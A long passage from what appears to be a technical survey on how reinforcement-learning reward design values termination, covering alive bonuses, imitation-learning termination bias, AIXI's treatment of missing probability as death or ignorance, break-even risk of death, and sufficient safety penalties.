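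A refusal that always scores 0 resembles death valued at 0. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability q, answering has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q), which is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the model should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is above about 82%.

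An optimal agent would still answer the questions above that threshold. But Che and colleagues prove that gradient-based training can drift toward refusing every question if answering them all loses points on average and the questions share a bounded confidence signal. In their experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. The average reward rises to 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement. They recommend having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and letting it abstain only after deployment, when its reported confidence is below the threshold.

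### Rewards for robots that must not fall

Roboticists commonly discourage early termination by rewarding survival. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds a survival reward to keep the robot from seeking to end episodes early at the beginning of training. *HuMBLE* (2026), on locomotion learned from human motion, adds a constant reward at each step for the same reason and to keep the total reward positive. *SoloParkour* (2024) adds 0.5 per step and also raises any negative total for a step to 0. This removes the incentive to die, but all the steps that would have been negative now get the same reward, and none is treated as worse than death.

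Positive rewards also let designers use termination as a punishment. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) trains a four-legged robot with limits on quantities such as joint torque. When the robot breaks a limit, the learning algorithm treats it as having died with probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation, but the simulation continues. On flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% under another constrained method, and it earned more reward. When every violation ended the reward stream with certainty, the robot earned nothing, apparently because it had too little chance to learn how to recover.

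Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, a simplification they say loses no generality if rewards have a lower bound. They also mention an earlier result that the learned policy will obey the limits if the designer adds a high enough constant to the rewards. The shift formula explains why this works, but it also means that the constant isn't neutral, because each added point makes survival more valuable relative to the task.

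*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies the reward at each step by 1 − δ and points out that this goes wrong when the reward includes penalties. If the robot's task reward is 1 and its penalty for using power is 3, its net reward is −2. Breaking a limit with δ = 0.5 changes that to −1, so the violation halves the loss. The paper fixes this by making every term non-negative, for instance by giving the robot a bonus that shrinks as it uses more power.

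That guarantees the right incentive but is stricter than necessary, because whether the robot gains by stopping its rewards depends only on the sign of the net reward. With a task reward of 5 and a penalty of 3, the net reward is 2, and the same violation reduces it to 1, which is still positive.

A robot rewarded for surviving may avoid dangerous actions even when its task requires them. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that when a robot learns to cross balance beams or stepping stones with no earlier training, it tends to stop short of the obstacle to avoid falling. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus that the robot receives only when its forward speed is close to the commanded speed. Unlike an alive bonus, this gives the robot nothing for standing still when it should be moving.

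Termination can have this effect even without an explicit penalty or bonus. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a training run in which a human expert could stop a robot policy. Each intervention ended the episode, but the reward for interventions was always 0. The policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode removed all future reward, which was itself a large penalty.

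The paper's solution is truncation, in which the episode still ends but the learning algorithm credits the agent with the estimated value of the state it would have reached next. Researchers often treat time limits the same way, since running out of time is not evidence of how well the agent would have done later. Truncation would be a mistake for a real death, because it would credit the agent for a future it doesn't have.

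Benchmarks also differ in the reward they give on the last step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that its version of the simulated Ant robot still receives its bonus of 1.0 on the step at which it fails, while a robot called Go1 receives 0 and HalfCheetah receives a penalty of 1. In the perilous environment, the last step's reward alone determines whether the gamble or the safe policy is better.

A designer can also cancel the effect of a constant. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the agent's reward at each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classic result that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and notes that setting Φ to 0 at every terminal state is enough to ensure this in episodic tasks.

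Adding a constant c to the reward at each step corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state where the agent is alive. If the potential is 0 at termination, the agent receives a bonus of c/(1 − γ) on its last step, which equals the discounted value of receiving c forever. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that dies receives a final bonus of 100, the same as it would have received by staying alive, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer living or dying.

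### Rewards learned from people

If the agent learns its rewards from human behaviour or judgments, the learning method, rather than a designer, may determine the constant.

In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward for an action increases with p, the probability the discriminator assigns to the action being the expert's. One common reward is −log(1 − p), which is never negative, and another is log p, which is never positive. Kostrikov and colleagues showed in 2018 that the choice between them can matter more than what the discriminator has learned.

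In their example, the expert walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. With the positive reward, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second. It gives about 0 for moving back from state 2 to state 1, because the expert never does that. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a discounted return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal gets about 1.06, so it gets a higher return than the expert by delaying the end of the episode.

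In another experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. This alive bonus, built into the reward formula, taught the agent to stay upright on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep its balance. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score.

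The same formula failed completely when a robot arm had to complete a task in as few steps as possible, even with 600 demonstrations. A third formula, log p − log(1 − p), can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end their episodes early.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects "survival bias" and "termination bias" and traces both to the implicit reward of 0 after termination. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues mark the absorbing state explicitly and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, as it does for every other state. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The 2020 paper objects that some tasks can end in several ways, only some of which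 are successes. With a single learned value for all endings, the agent can't tell which one to aim for.

Learning from human preferences leaves the constant undetermined. People compare two short segments of behaviour, and the algorithm fits rewards that explain their choices. Under a common model, people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total reward. If both segments have 20 steps, adding 1 to every reward raises both totals by 20 and leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so collecting more such comparisons doesn't help determine the constant.

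*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) says that this is harmless if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length, but not in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. It suggests this may be part of why researchers so often force all tasks to have a fixed length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that an arbitrary constant can then determine whether termination is desirable. One solution it offers is to add transitions from the absorbing state to itself, with a reward of 0, to the training data. The data then include comparisons between being alive and having finished, so the constant is no longer arbitrary.

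### Comparing death with the lives on offer

A designer can check for these problems before training by calculating three values, using the same formula and discounting as the agent:

- the value of immediate termination, including any reward on the last step, any reward in the absorbing state and any credit for what would have come next
- the value of the worst life on offer, which is the lowest value among policies that don't end the episode by failing
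- the value of the best life on offer, which is the highest value among those policies.

If termination is worth more than the best life, the agent will end the episode as soon as it can. If termination is worth less than the worst life, the agent will prefer any life to certain death, though it may still risk death for a chance at a better life. If the value of termination falls in between, the agent's choice depends on its situation, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should ever prefer to die.

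In the example of the goal and the ledge, a penalty of 1 per step gives the worst life a value of −100 and the best life a value of −3.2, so termination, with a value of 0, is better than both. With an alive bonus of 1 per step, both lives are worth more than 0 and the agent won't step off the ledge. But the best life is then standing still, with a value of 100, so the designer also needs to check which policy has the highest value.

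This check needs more than one starting point. With the step cost, an agent that starts 20 steps from the goal can expect a value of about 31 from walking there, well above 0. The value of walking falls with distance and becomes negative at 47 steps. A designer who tested only short distances would see the agent always walk to the goal, and would first see it step off the ledge when it started farther away.

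## Treating missing probability as ignorance instead of death

A shift in the rewards can reverse AIμ's choice between life and death because the agent treats measure loss as death and values death at 0. Wyeth and Hutter question whether measure loss means death. A program in AIXI's class may stop producing percepts for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival, and they know of no strong argument that measure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance instead, so that the interaction continues but some of the agent's hypotheses no longer predict what comes next.

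### How well measure loss tracks death

Either measure loss or destruction can occur without the other. A short program may print the first thousand percepts correctly and then halt, even though nothing threatens the agent at step 1,001. Another program may represent the destruction of a robot as an endless run of black camera images with a reward of 0. In Martin and colleagues' terms, that program has a death state, but its probabilities sum to 1 at every step. If an agent believed this program, it would expect to lose its body without any measure loss.

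Wyeth and Hutter describe a literal view, on which one of the candidates really generates the percepts and the missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends. On a more pragmatic view, the Bayesian mixture is a good way to combine many predictions, and none of the candidates has to be true. When a candidate stops producing output, the mixture has one fewer prediction, and that candidate's share of the probability is left over.

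*Solomonoff induction* treats semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity and argues against interpreting the missing probability as the end of the universe. Binary sequences are studied partly because they can encode any prediction problem. If they can, a modeller who thinks the world might end can encode that event in the sequence and doesn't need missing probability to represent it.

*The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (Campbell, 2013) defends the literal view with the example of a black box that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. At each point the box may stamp a 0, stamp a 1 or stop for good, so a predictor needs three probabilities, and the missing probability is the third. If the predictor assigns all the probability to 0 and 1, the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate no longer covers boxes that can stop. This is a good reason to leave some probability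 for an ending, but it doesn't show that the amount AIXI's programs leave over matches the danger to the agent.

### A probability for every finite and infinite history

A semimeasure ν gives each finite history x the probability ν(x) that the interaction starts with x. An agent with more general goals than a sum of rewards also needs probabilities for complicated events, such as a robot never entering the same room twice. Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem supplies them. If ν gives the empty history probability 1, there is exactly one probability measure P over all finite and infinite histories such that, for every x,

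ν(x) = P(the history is x or a continuation of x)

The proof uses Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result that extends probabilities from simple events to combinations of them. P gives each finite history exactly the probability that goes missing there:

P(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa)

where the sum runs over all one-step continuations xa. In an example of Campbell's, a sequence starts with 010 with probability 0.6, with 0100 with probability 0.3 and with 0101 with probability 0.1. P therefore gives probability 0.2 to the sequence that consists of 010 and nothing more. In the perilous environment, where action 2 pays 2 points but ends the interaction half the time, an agent that always takes action 2 receives no percepts with probability 1/2, exactly one with probability 1/4, exactly two with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so none is left for infinite histories.

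The theorem fixes the probability of each finite history but not its utility. On the death reading, a finite history is a complete life, and the designer may give it any utility. Wyeth and Hutter define a general version of AIXI that assigns a utility to every history, finite or infinite, and maximises the average utility under P. The recursive value function is the special case where the utility is the sum of the discounted rewards received. A designer could also make the utility depend on how a history ended, so that a space probe that sent its data home before it failed scores higher than one that didn't.

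On the ignorance reading, a finite history is only the beginning of an infinite one, and the agent doesn't know the rest.

### The worst case over a credal set

Wyeth and Hutter express this ignorance with imprecise probability, a theory in which an agent's beliefs can be a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Here the credal set contains every probability measure over infinite histories that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. Informally, each of these measures spreads the probability missing at x in some way over the infinite continuations of x.

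After 010 in Campbell's example, the next symbol is 0 with probability at least 0.3/0.6 = 1/2, and 1 with probability at least 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The remaining 1/3 is unallocated. The credal set contains every way of dividing it between 0 and 1, so the probability of a 0 can be anything from 1/2 to 5/6.

An agent with many distributions has many expected values for each policy, and it needs a rule for comparing policies. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

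∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the minimum probability, under ν, of a history with a utility of at least b. The probability missing at x counts towards this minimum only if every infinite continuation of x has a utility of at least b. If f can be negative, the integral has a second term, ∫ [ν(f ≥ b) − 1] db over all b below 0. When no probability is missing, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

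Suppose that after 010, a 0 is worth 10 and a 1 is worth 4. For b up to 4, every continuation qualifies, so the guaranteed probability is 1 and this part of the integral is 4 × 1 = 4. For b between 4 and 10, only continuations that start with 0 qualify. Their guaranteed probability is 1/2, which adds 6 × 1/2 = 3, for a total of 7. The worst distribution in the credal set gives the unallocated 1/3 to the symbol 1, and its expected value is also 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 4 = 7.

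The two numbers are always equal for bounded utilities and semimeasures of this kind, by a theorem that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1995. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, as if an opponent decided where the missing probability went. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose outcomes are known only up to a credal set, and treats the problem as a zero-sum game. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, 2026) compares agents that prepare for the worst case with conventional ones.

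### When the two readings agree

Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for non-negative utilities, the Choquet integral is also an ordinary expected value under P if each finite history is given the utility of its worst infinite continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to what the agent has already earned. The recursive value function also gives a history that ends after t steps the total of its t rewards, so the recursive value and the Choquet integral are equal for every policy.

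This covers AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1, as long as 0 is a possible reward. AIXI then behaves the same whether its designer interprets the missing probability as death or as ignorance. With other reward ranges, the two interpretations can lead to different behaviour. If the lowest possible reward is m, the worst-case agent assigns the missing probability a reward of m at every step. Treating the missing probability as ignorance is therefore equivalent to treating it as a death state whose reward is always the lowest possible.

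### Shifting the rewards

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the weighted sum of rewards in every infinite history by cΓₜ, where Γₜ is the total weight. The credal set contains only distributions over infinite histories, so every expected value, including the lowest, rises by the same amount. After division by Γₜ, every policy's value rises by c, so the policies keep their order. Under the recursive value function, a policy's value instead rises by cD/Γₜ, which depends on the policy's discounted lifetime D.

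Theorem 8, by which AIμ takes a fatal action if all rewards are negative, therefore does not carry over to the ignorance reading. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, an action with a measure loss of 1 is worth −1, the lowest possible value, so the agent avoids it whenever an alternative is worth more.

The same happens with rewards from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.99, AIμ values death at 0 and prefers it to 69 steps at −1 followed by a reward of 1 at every later step. A worst-case agent values death at −1, so it accepts the bad steps. The tripwire proposed by Martin and colleagues would therefore not work on such an agent, since no choice of reward range can make a certain loss of measure attractive to it.

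In the perilous environment the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the missing probability earns at least 1 per step. Let v be the worst-case value of always taking action 2. With probability 1/2 the agent receives 2 and faces the same situation again. Otherwise the imagined opponent gives it 1 at this step and every later one. Each step carries half of the remaining weight, so

v = 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × v) + 1/2 × 1 = 1 + v/4

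and v = 4/3. Always taking action 1 is still worth 1, so the agent gambles. Under the recursive value function the gamble is worth only 2/3. The difference comes from the steps after termination, which together have an expected weight of 2/3 and which the worst-case agent credits with 1 point each. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, the gamble is worth −5/3 and the safe policy −2, so the gamble is still ahead by 1/3.

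However, changing the set of possible rewards can reverse the choice. If the designer declares that a reward of 0 is possible, even though the environment never gives it, the missing probability counts as a reward of 0 in the worst case. The gamble is then worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe option. As with an explicit death reward, the gamble is better only if the lowest possible reward is above 1/2.

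In the worst case, the rule that action 2 gives 2 points also need not hold, since the opponent may give 1 point instead. If the credal set contained only histories where the rule holds, always taking action 2 would be worth 2.

If termination is real, the worst-case agent makes a mistake. It expects at least 4/3 from the gamble but gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 it could have had safely. The perilous environment is defined so that action 2 ends the interaction, so the missing probability does not represent ignorance. The ignorance reading is more plausible for AIXI's mixture, where probability is missing because some programs stop, and nobody intended the missing probability to represent a danger.

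### Computability and optimal policies

The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. For infinite histories, Wyeth and Hutter consider utilities that are continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate them from below. If the probabilities of histories are also lower semicomputable, so is the worst-case value of a policy. In a lower semicomputable environment, the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable too.

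This works because an algorithm can begin by assuming the worst about everything it hasn't computed yet. When it finds another program that produces the next percept, some probability moves from the worst continuation to one that is at least as good, so the estimate never falls. If missing probability is treated as death, negative rewards mean the estimate can move in either direction. It falls if a program that the algorithm had counted as finished turns out to continue with a reward of −1, and rises if the reward is 1.

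Wyeth and Hutter say that the gain from approximation from below is limited. It doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's method for approximating AIXI, which only needs estimates that converge, but it may help prove that AIXItl, a version with limited computing resources, converges to AIXI. Approximation from below is also often no longer possible after the agent updates on new percepts. The agent can get around this by comparing policies on the part of the integral that covers histories consistent with what it has seen, without dividing by the probability of those histories.

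General utilities can also leave an agent with no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, there is no discounting, and the agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever receives 0.

Continuity rules this out. A utility function is continuous if, for any chosen margin, a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility to within that margin. The utility in the example is not continuous, because even after a million steps of waiting, the agent could still receive either almost 1 or nothing. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous, because the total weight on the remaining rewards shrinks to zero. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

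### Pessimism and normalisation

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An agent that doesn't know where the missing probability belongs could also assume the best, or something in between. In the perilous environment, if a reward of 0 is also possible, always taking action 2 is worth between 2/3 and 2. An agent that takes a weighted average of these two values chooses action 2 unless it gives the worst case at least 3/4 of the weight, and the semimeasure doesn't determine what that weight should be.

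They also suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise the probabilities. Solomonoff normalisation rescales them to sum to 1. After 010, it changes 1/2 and 1/6 to 3/4 and 1/4, which is one of the many distributions in the credal set. In the perilous environment, this normalisation removes termination, so always taking action 2 has a value of 2.

According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), normalisation keeps the universal predictor's dominance over the other candidates, so it still predicts just as well. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found a case where it predicts better. They considered sequences in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. The normalised predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1, but the unnormalised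 predictor's does not on some of these sequences.

The two predictors differ only in the missing probability, so on those sequences the unnormalised predictor must keep reserving some probability for an ending that never comes, and this probability does not shrink to zero. An agent that treated it as the chance of death would keep expecting to die. This favours normalisation when the sequence does continue, but Campbell's objection applies when it might stop.

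Researchers have not agreed on how to normalise. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's method the most attractive but point out that it isn't the only one. *Solomonoff induction* notes that the normalised prior is only limit-computable, meaning an algorithm's estimates of it converge but may rise and fall on the way. It asks why anyone who accepts this wouldn't mix all limit-computable measures. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, lists the choice of normalisation among its open questions.

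A newer proposal, *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, avoids missing probability by turning every program into a proper probability measure. If a program already computes one, the algorithm leaves it unchanged. If a program fails, the algorithm keeps the constraints from its earlier output and fills in the rest by a fixed convention. The resulting mixture is limit-computable, and no finite histories remain. For an agent, though, the convention would determine which rewards follow a failed prediction, so the designer would still have to choose it carefully.

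Some ways of valuing death can't be written as a Choquet integral, because the integral always gives an ended history the utility of its worst continuation. With rewards from −1 to 1, for example, death can't have a value of 0, above the worst life and below the best. Death also can't be worse than every possible life unless the designer adds a lower reward to the set of possible rewards. A designer who wants either valuation can use the general version of AIXI, with a separate utility for each finite history, but the guarantee of approximation from below may then fail.

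### What the designer has to specify

The table shows the value of always taking action 2 in the perilous environment under each treatment of the missing probability, with the safe policy for comparison.

| Treatment | Rewards 1 and 2 | A reward of 0 also possible | Rewards 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst case | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

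A designer who treats missing probability as death has to either set a utility for histories that end, or accept the sum of the rewards so far and check where zero, the implied reward after death, lies in the reward range. The designer also needs a reason to believe that the agent's hypotheses lose probability at the points where the agent would actually die.

If we treat missing probability as ignorance, it no longer matters where zero lies in the reward range. But the designer has to specify the lowest possible reward, which affects the agent even if no environment ever gives it. To normalise instead, the designer has to choose a method. With either approach, the designer has to model real dangers explicitly, because the missing probability no longer represents them.

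An explicit death state makes the choice of treatment irrelevant for dangers that the designer knows about. If the fatal outcome of action 2 is a percept with reward 0 that repeats forever, the perilous environment has no missing probability, and every treatment values the gamble at 2/3. The choice then matters only for probability that the agent's hypotheses still leave unassigned.

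## Sizing the loss from death when rewards are bounded

A designer who gives the agent an explicit death state must decide how bad death should be by choosing that state's reward. Bounding the rewards doesn't determine this choice, because the agent weighs what it would lose by dying against what it could gain by taking the risk, and the same bounds allow almost any ratio between the two.

### The break-even risk

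Suppose the agent can choose between a safe option with value v and a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the agent's future has value w. If it fails, the agent dies and its future has the death value d, which is below v, while w is above v. With a probability of death p, the gamble is worth (1 − p)w + pd. This is more than v when

p < (w − v)/(w − d)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and death is valued at 0, an agent choosing between a safe option worth 0.5 and a gamble worth 0.6 if it succeeds has a break-even risk of 0.1/0.6, or one in six. The agent accepts any risk of death below that, so it would take a risk just under that of one round of Russian roulette to raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

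The formula agrees with the results for the perilous environment. An agent that takes action 2 once, survives and then stays with action 1 has a value of 1.5, compared with 1 for the safe policy. With death at 0, the break-even risk is 0.5/1.5, or one in three. The actual risk is one in two, so the agent avoids action 2. Raising the death value to 1/2 raises the break-even risk to one in two, which matches the actual risk and gives the tie found earlier.

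To choose a death value, the designer can solve the formula for d:

d = w − (w − v)/p

For the gamble with v = 0.5 and w = 0.6, the results are:

| Death value | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 2 |
| 0 | 1 in 6 |
| −1 | 1 in 16 |
| −10 | 1 in 106 |
| −999 | 1 in 9,996 |

The designer usually doesn't know which gambles the agent will meet. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and death has value d, the most tempting gamble is one that raises the agent's value from 0 to 1, and its break-even risk is 1/(1 − d). With a death value of −999, the agent therefore never accepts a risk above one in a thousand in a single choice.

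The guarantee doesn't cover a series of choices. An agent that takes ten gambles, each with a one-in-six risk of death, has only a 16% chance of surviving them all. If the agent expects more gambles after the current one, w has to include their risks.

### Compressing the ordinary rewards

Some theorems require all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that treats measure loss as death always values death at 0. The designer can still make death worse relative to ordinary outcomes by replacing each ordinary reward r with 0.999 + 0.001r, which puts all ordinary rewards between 0.999 and 1.

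The safe option is now worth 0.9995 and the successful gamble 0.9996. The break-even risk falls from one in six to one in 9,996. No gamble is worth a risk of death above one in a thousand, because the agent can gain at most 0.001 and would lose at least 0.999 by dying.

The bounds are the same as before, and the agent chooses as if the designer had left ordinary rewards alone and set the death value to −999, because the formula for the new rewards turns −999 into 0. If the designer had squeezed the death value too, nothing would have changed, since the ratio would have stayed the same.

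Compressing the rewards makes the task hardly matter to the agent. It would accept the worst possible life instead of the best to remove a 0.1% risk of death. Learning also becomes harder, because an error of 0.001 in an estimated value, once negligible, is now as large as the whole difference between doing the task perfectly and not doing it at all.

### An agent that already has nearly everything

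One objection to bounded utilities is that a nearly satisfied agent has no reason to go on living. If it has already reached 99.999% of the utility it could have, a longer life can add almost nothing. Whether this is a problem depends on what the bound applies to and what the agent would lose by dying.

If the bound applies to the reward at each step, there is no problem. An agent that earns 0.99999 per step has almost no room for improvement, but if death gives a reward of 0, it would lose nearly the maximum by dying.

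With geometric discounting, the total discounted reward over a whole life is also bounded. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has lived for 1,146 steps has less than 0.001% of its original total discount weight ahead of it. Its break-even risk of death is still the same as at the first step, because its past rewards don't depend on what it does next and its possible gains and losses have shrunk by the same factor.

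The objection does apply when the designer gives the agent a utility function over its whole history that flattens out near its maximum. Suppose such an agent expects a utility of 0.99999 out of 1 from its present plans and would lose all of it by dying. If it then discovers that the universe is far larger than it thought, the new opportunities can add at most 0.00001, so the agent won't accept a risk of death above one in 100,000 to pursue them.

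Suppose instead that the agent has already secured the 0.99999 and would keep it after death. It then loses at most 0.00001 by dying, so it would rather die than let an accident undo 0.0001 of what it has achieved. The same bound makes one agent extremely timid and the other careless with its life because their death values differ. A designer can avoid both results by bounding the rewards at each step, without imposing a separate bound on their discounted sum.

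### Finite penalties that keep an agent safe

Control theorists have worked out how large a penalty for failure must be when failure is avoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. A robot that has just driven off a ledge is outside the kernel even though it hasn't hit the ground yet.

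They subtract a penalty P from the agent's reward when it fails, after which it receives nothing more. They assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. They then prove that P has a finite threshold above which an agent that starts in the kernel and acts optimally never leaves, and earns as much reward as any safe agent could. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, because a safe agent never incurs them.

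In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

P* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

The terms have the following meanings:

- R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel.
- R_leave is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead into the kernel.
- R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does.
- V_min is the lowest value that a safe agent can have anywhere in the kernel, as a discounted total that nobody has divided by the remaining weight.

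The first term in the brackets is the most reward an agent could collect on its way to failure. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of the penalty, which is T steps away for an agent at the edge of the kernel.

In one example, rewards range from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the lowest safe value is 0. If failure comes within 10 steps, the term in brackets is 6.86 + 1.11 = 7.97. Dividing by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 gives a penalty threshold of about 23, a little more than twice the best possible life's discounted total of 10. If failure can take 100 steps, the term in brackets is 11.11, but 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.000027, so the threshold rises to about 420,000.

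Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach a similar result for an agent that receives −C at every step after failure. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. At high speed, a collision may be inevitable well before it happens, but the car's stopping time limits how far ahead the agent has to look. If a doomed agent always fails within H steps, the best it can do is to collect the maximum reward for H steps and −C from then on. A safe agent receives at least the minimum reward forever. The safe life is better if

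C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With the same numbers as before, C must exceed 1.87 for 10 steps and about 37,600 for 100 steps. When γ = 0.9, a penalty of C at every step forever has a discounted total of 10C, so these values correspond to single penalties of about 19 and 376,000. The two formulas were derived separately and differ slightly in timing, but they give penalties of similar size.

Both are cautious, since they assume the highest rewards on the way to failure and the lowest in safety. The actual threshold depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that can crash or drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 at its target position and speed and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the target position at any speed, it could collect reward while moving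 quickly towards failure, and the threshold rose to 111. When high speeds and thruster use earned negative rewards, some safe states became unattractive, and the penalty had to be at least 136.

The timing of the penalty also matters. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end, but gains reward while it falls. If the fall takes 1 unit of time and the agent's time horizon is also 1, the penalty for hitting the ground must be above 4.4. For a fall of 3 units, it must be above 39. A penalty at the ledge would need to be only about 1.6 for the shorter fall, because the robot would receive it immediately. Massiani and colleagues conclude that, in general, when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

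Choosing an enormous penalty to be safe can have drawbacks. Thomas and colleagues found that larger values of C led to fewer safety violations but slower learning. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Their proof covers only exact value functions, and they write that it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the values.

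### When no action is perfectly safe

The guarantee in *Safe Value Functions* assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect the guarantee to extend to noisy systems that have some states where the agent can stay safe regardless of the noise. If every action carries some risk, no such states exist, and the designer has to decide how much risk to allow.

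A penalty can't reliably enforce that decision. In their example, a system can stay where it is for no reward or make a move that earns a reward and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, where failure at the next step counts for a tenth of its probability, so the best permitted policy makes the move 10% of the time. With a penalty P, making the move with probability θ brings an expected discounted reward of 0.1θ and an expected discounted penalty of 0.01θP. There are then three cases:

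- If P is below 10, the agent always makes the move.
- If P is above 10, it never does.
- If P is exactly 10, every value of θ is equally good, including 10% and 100%.

No penalty makes 10% the only best choice. The agent's value is linear in θ, so the best θ is at one end of its range unless the line is flat. A designer who wants a particular level of risk can impose it as a separate constraint, but the best policy may then have to randomize.

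A penalty can still make the agent choose the least dangerous policy available, if policies differ enough in their danger. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting that always end eventually, either safely or in an unsafe state. Their sufficient penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

Here D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its risk. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

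The reasoning is the same as for the break-even risk. A riskier policy can earn at most (R_max − R_min) × D more along the way. If its probability of failure is higher by at least C, a penalty of (R_max − R_min) × D / C cancels that gain. With rewards from 0 to 1 and D = 100, the penalty is 1,000 when C is 0.1 and 100,000 when C is 0.001. It grows without limit as C, the smallest difference in risk, approaches zero.

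Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty, like the others. They also state that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards are, but this is too strong. When rewards range from −1 to 0, the formula gives a penalty of −1. Yet an agent one step from a goal worth 0 and one step from lava worth −0.5 goes to the goal.

Since designers rarely know C or D, the paper's algorithm raises the penalty during training, using the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. In a small grid with lava, the learned penalty grew as the agent's moves became less reliable. In a harder simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less often than one trained with an ordinary reward and two trained with a cost limit of zero, but it earned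 less reward because it took longer routes.

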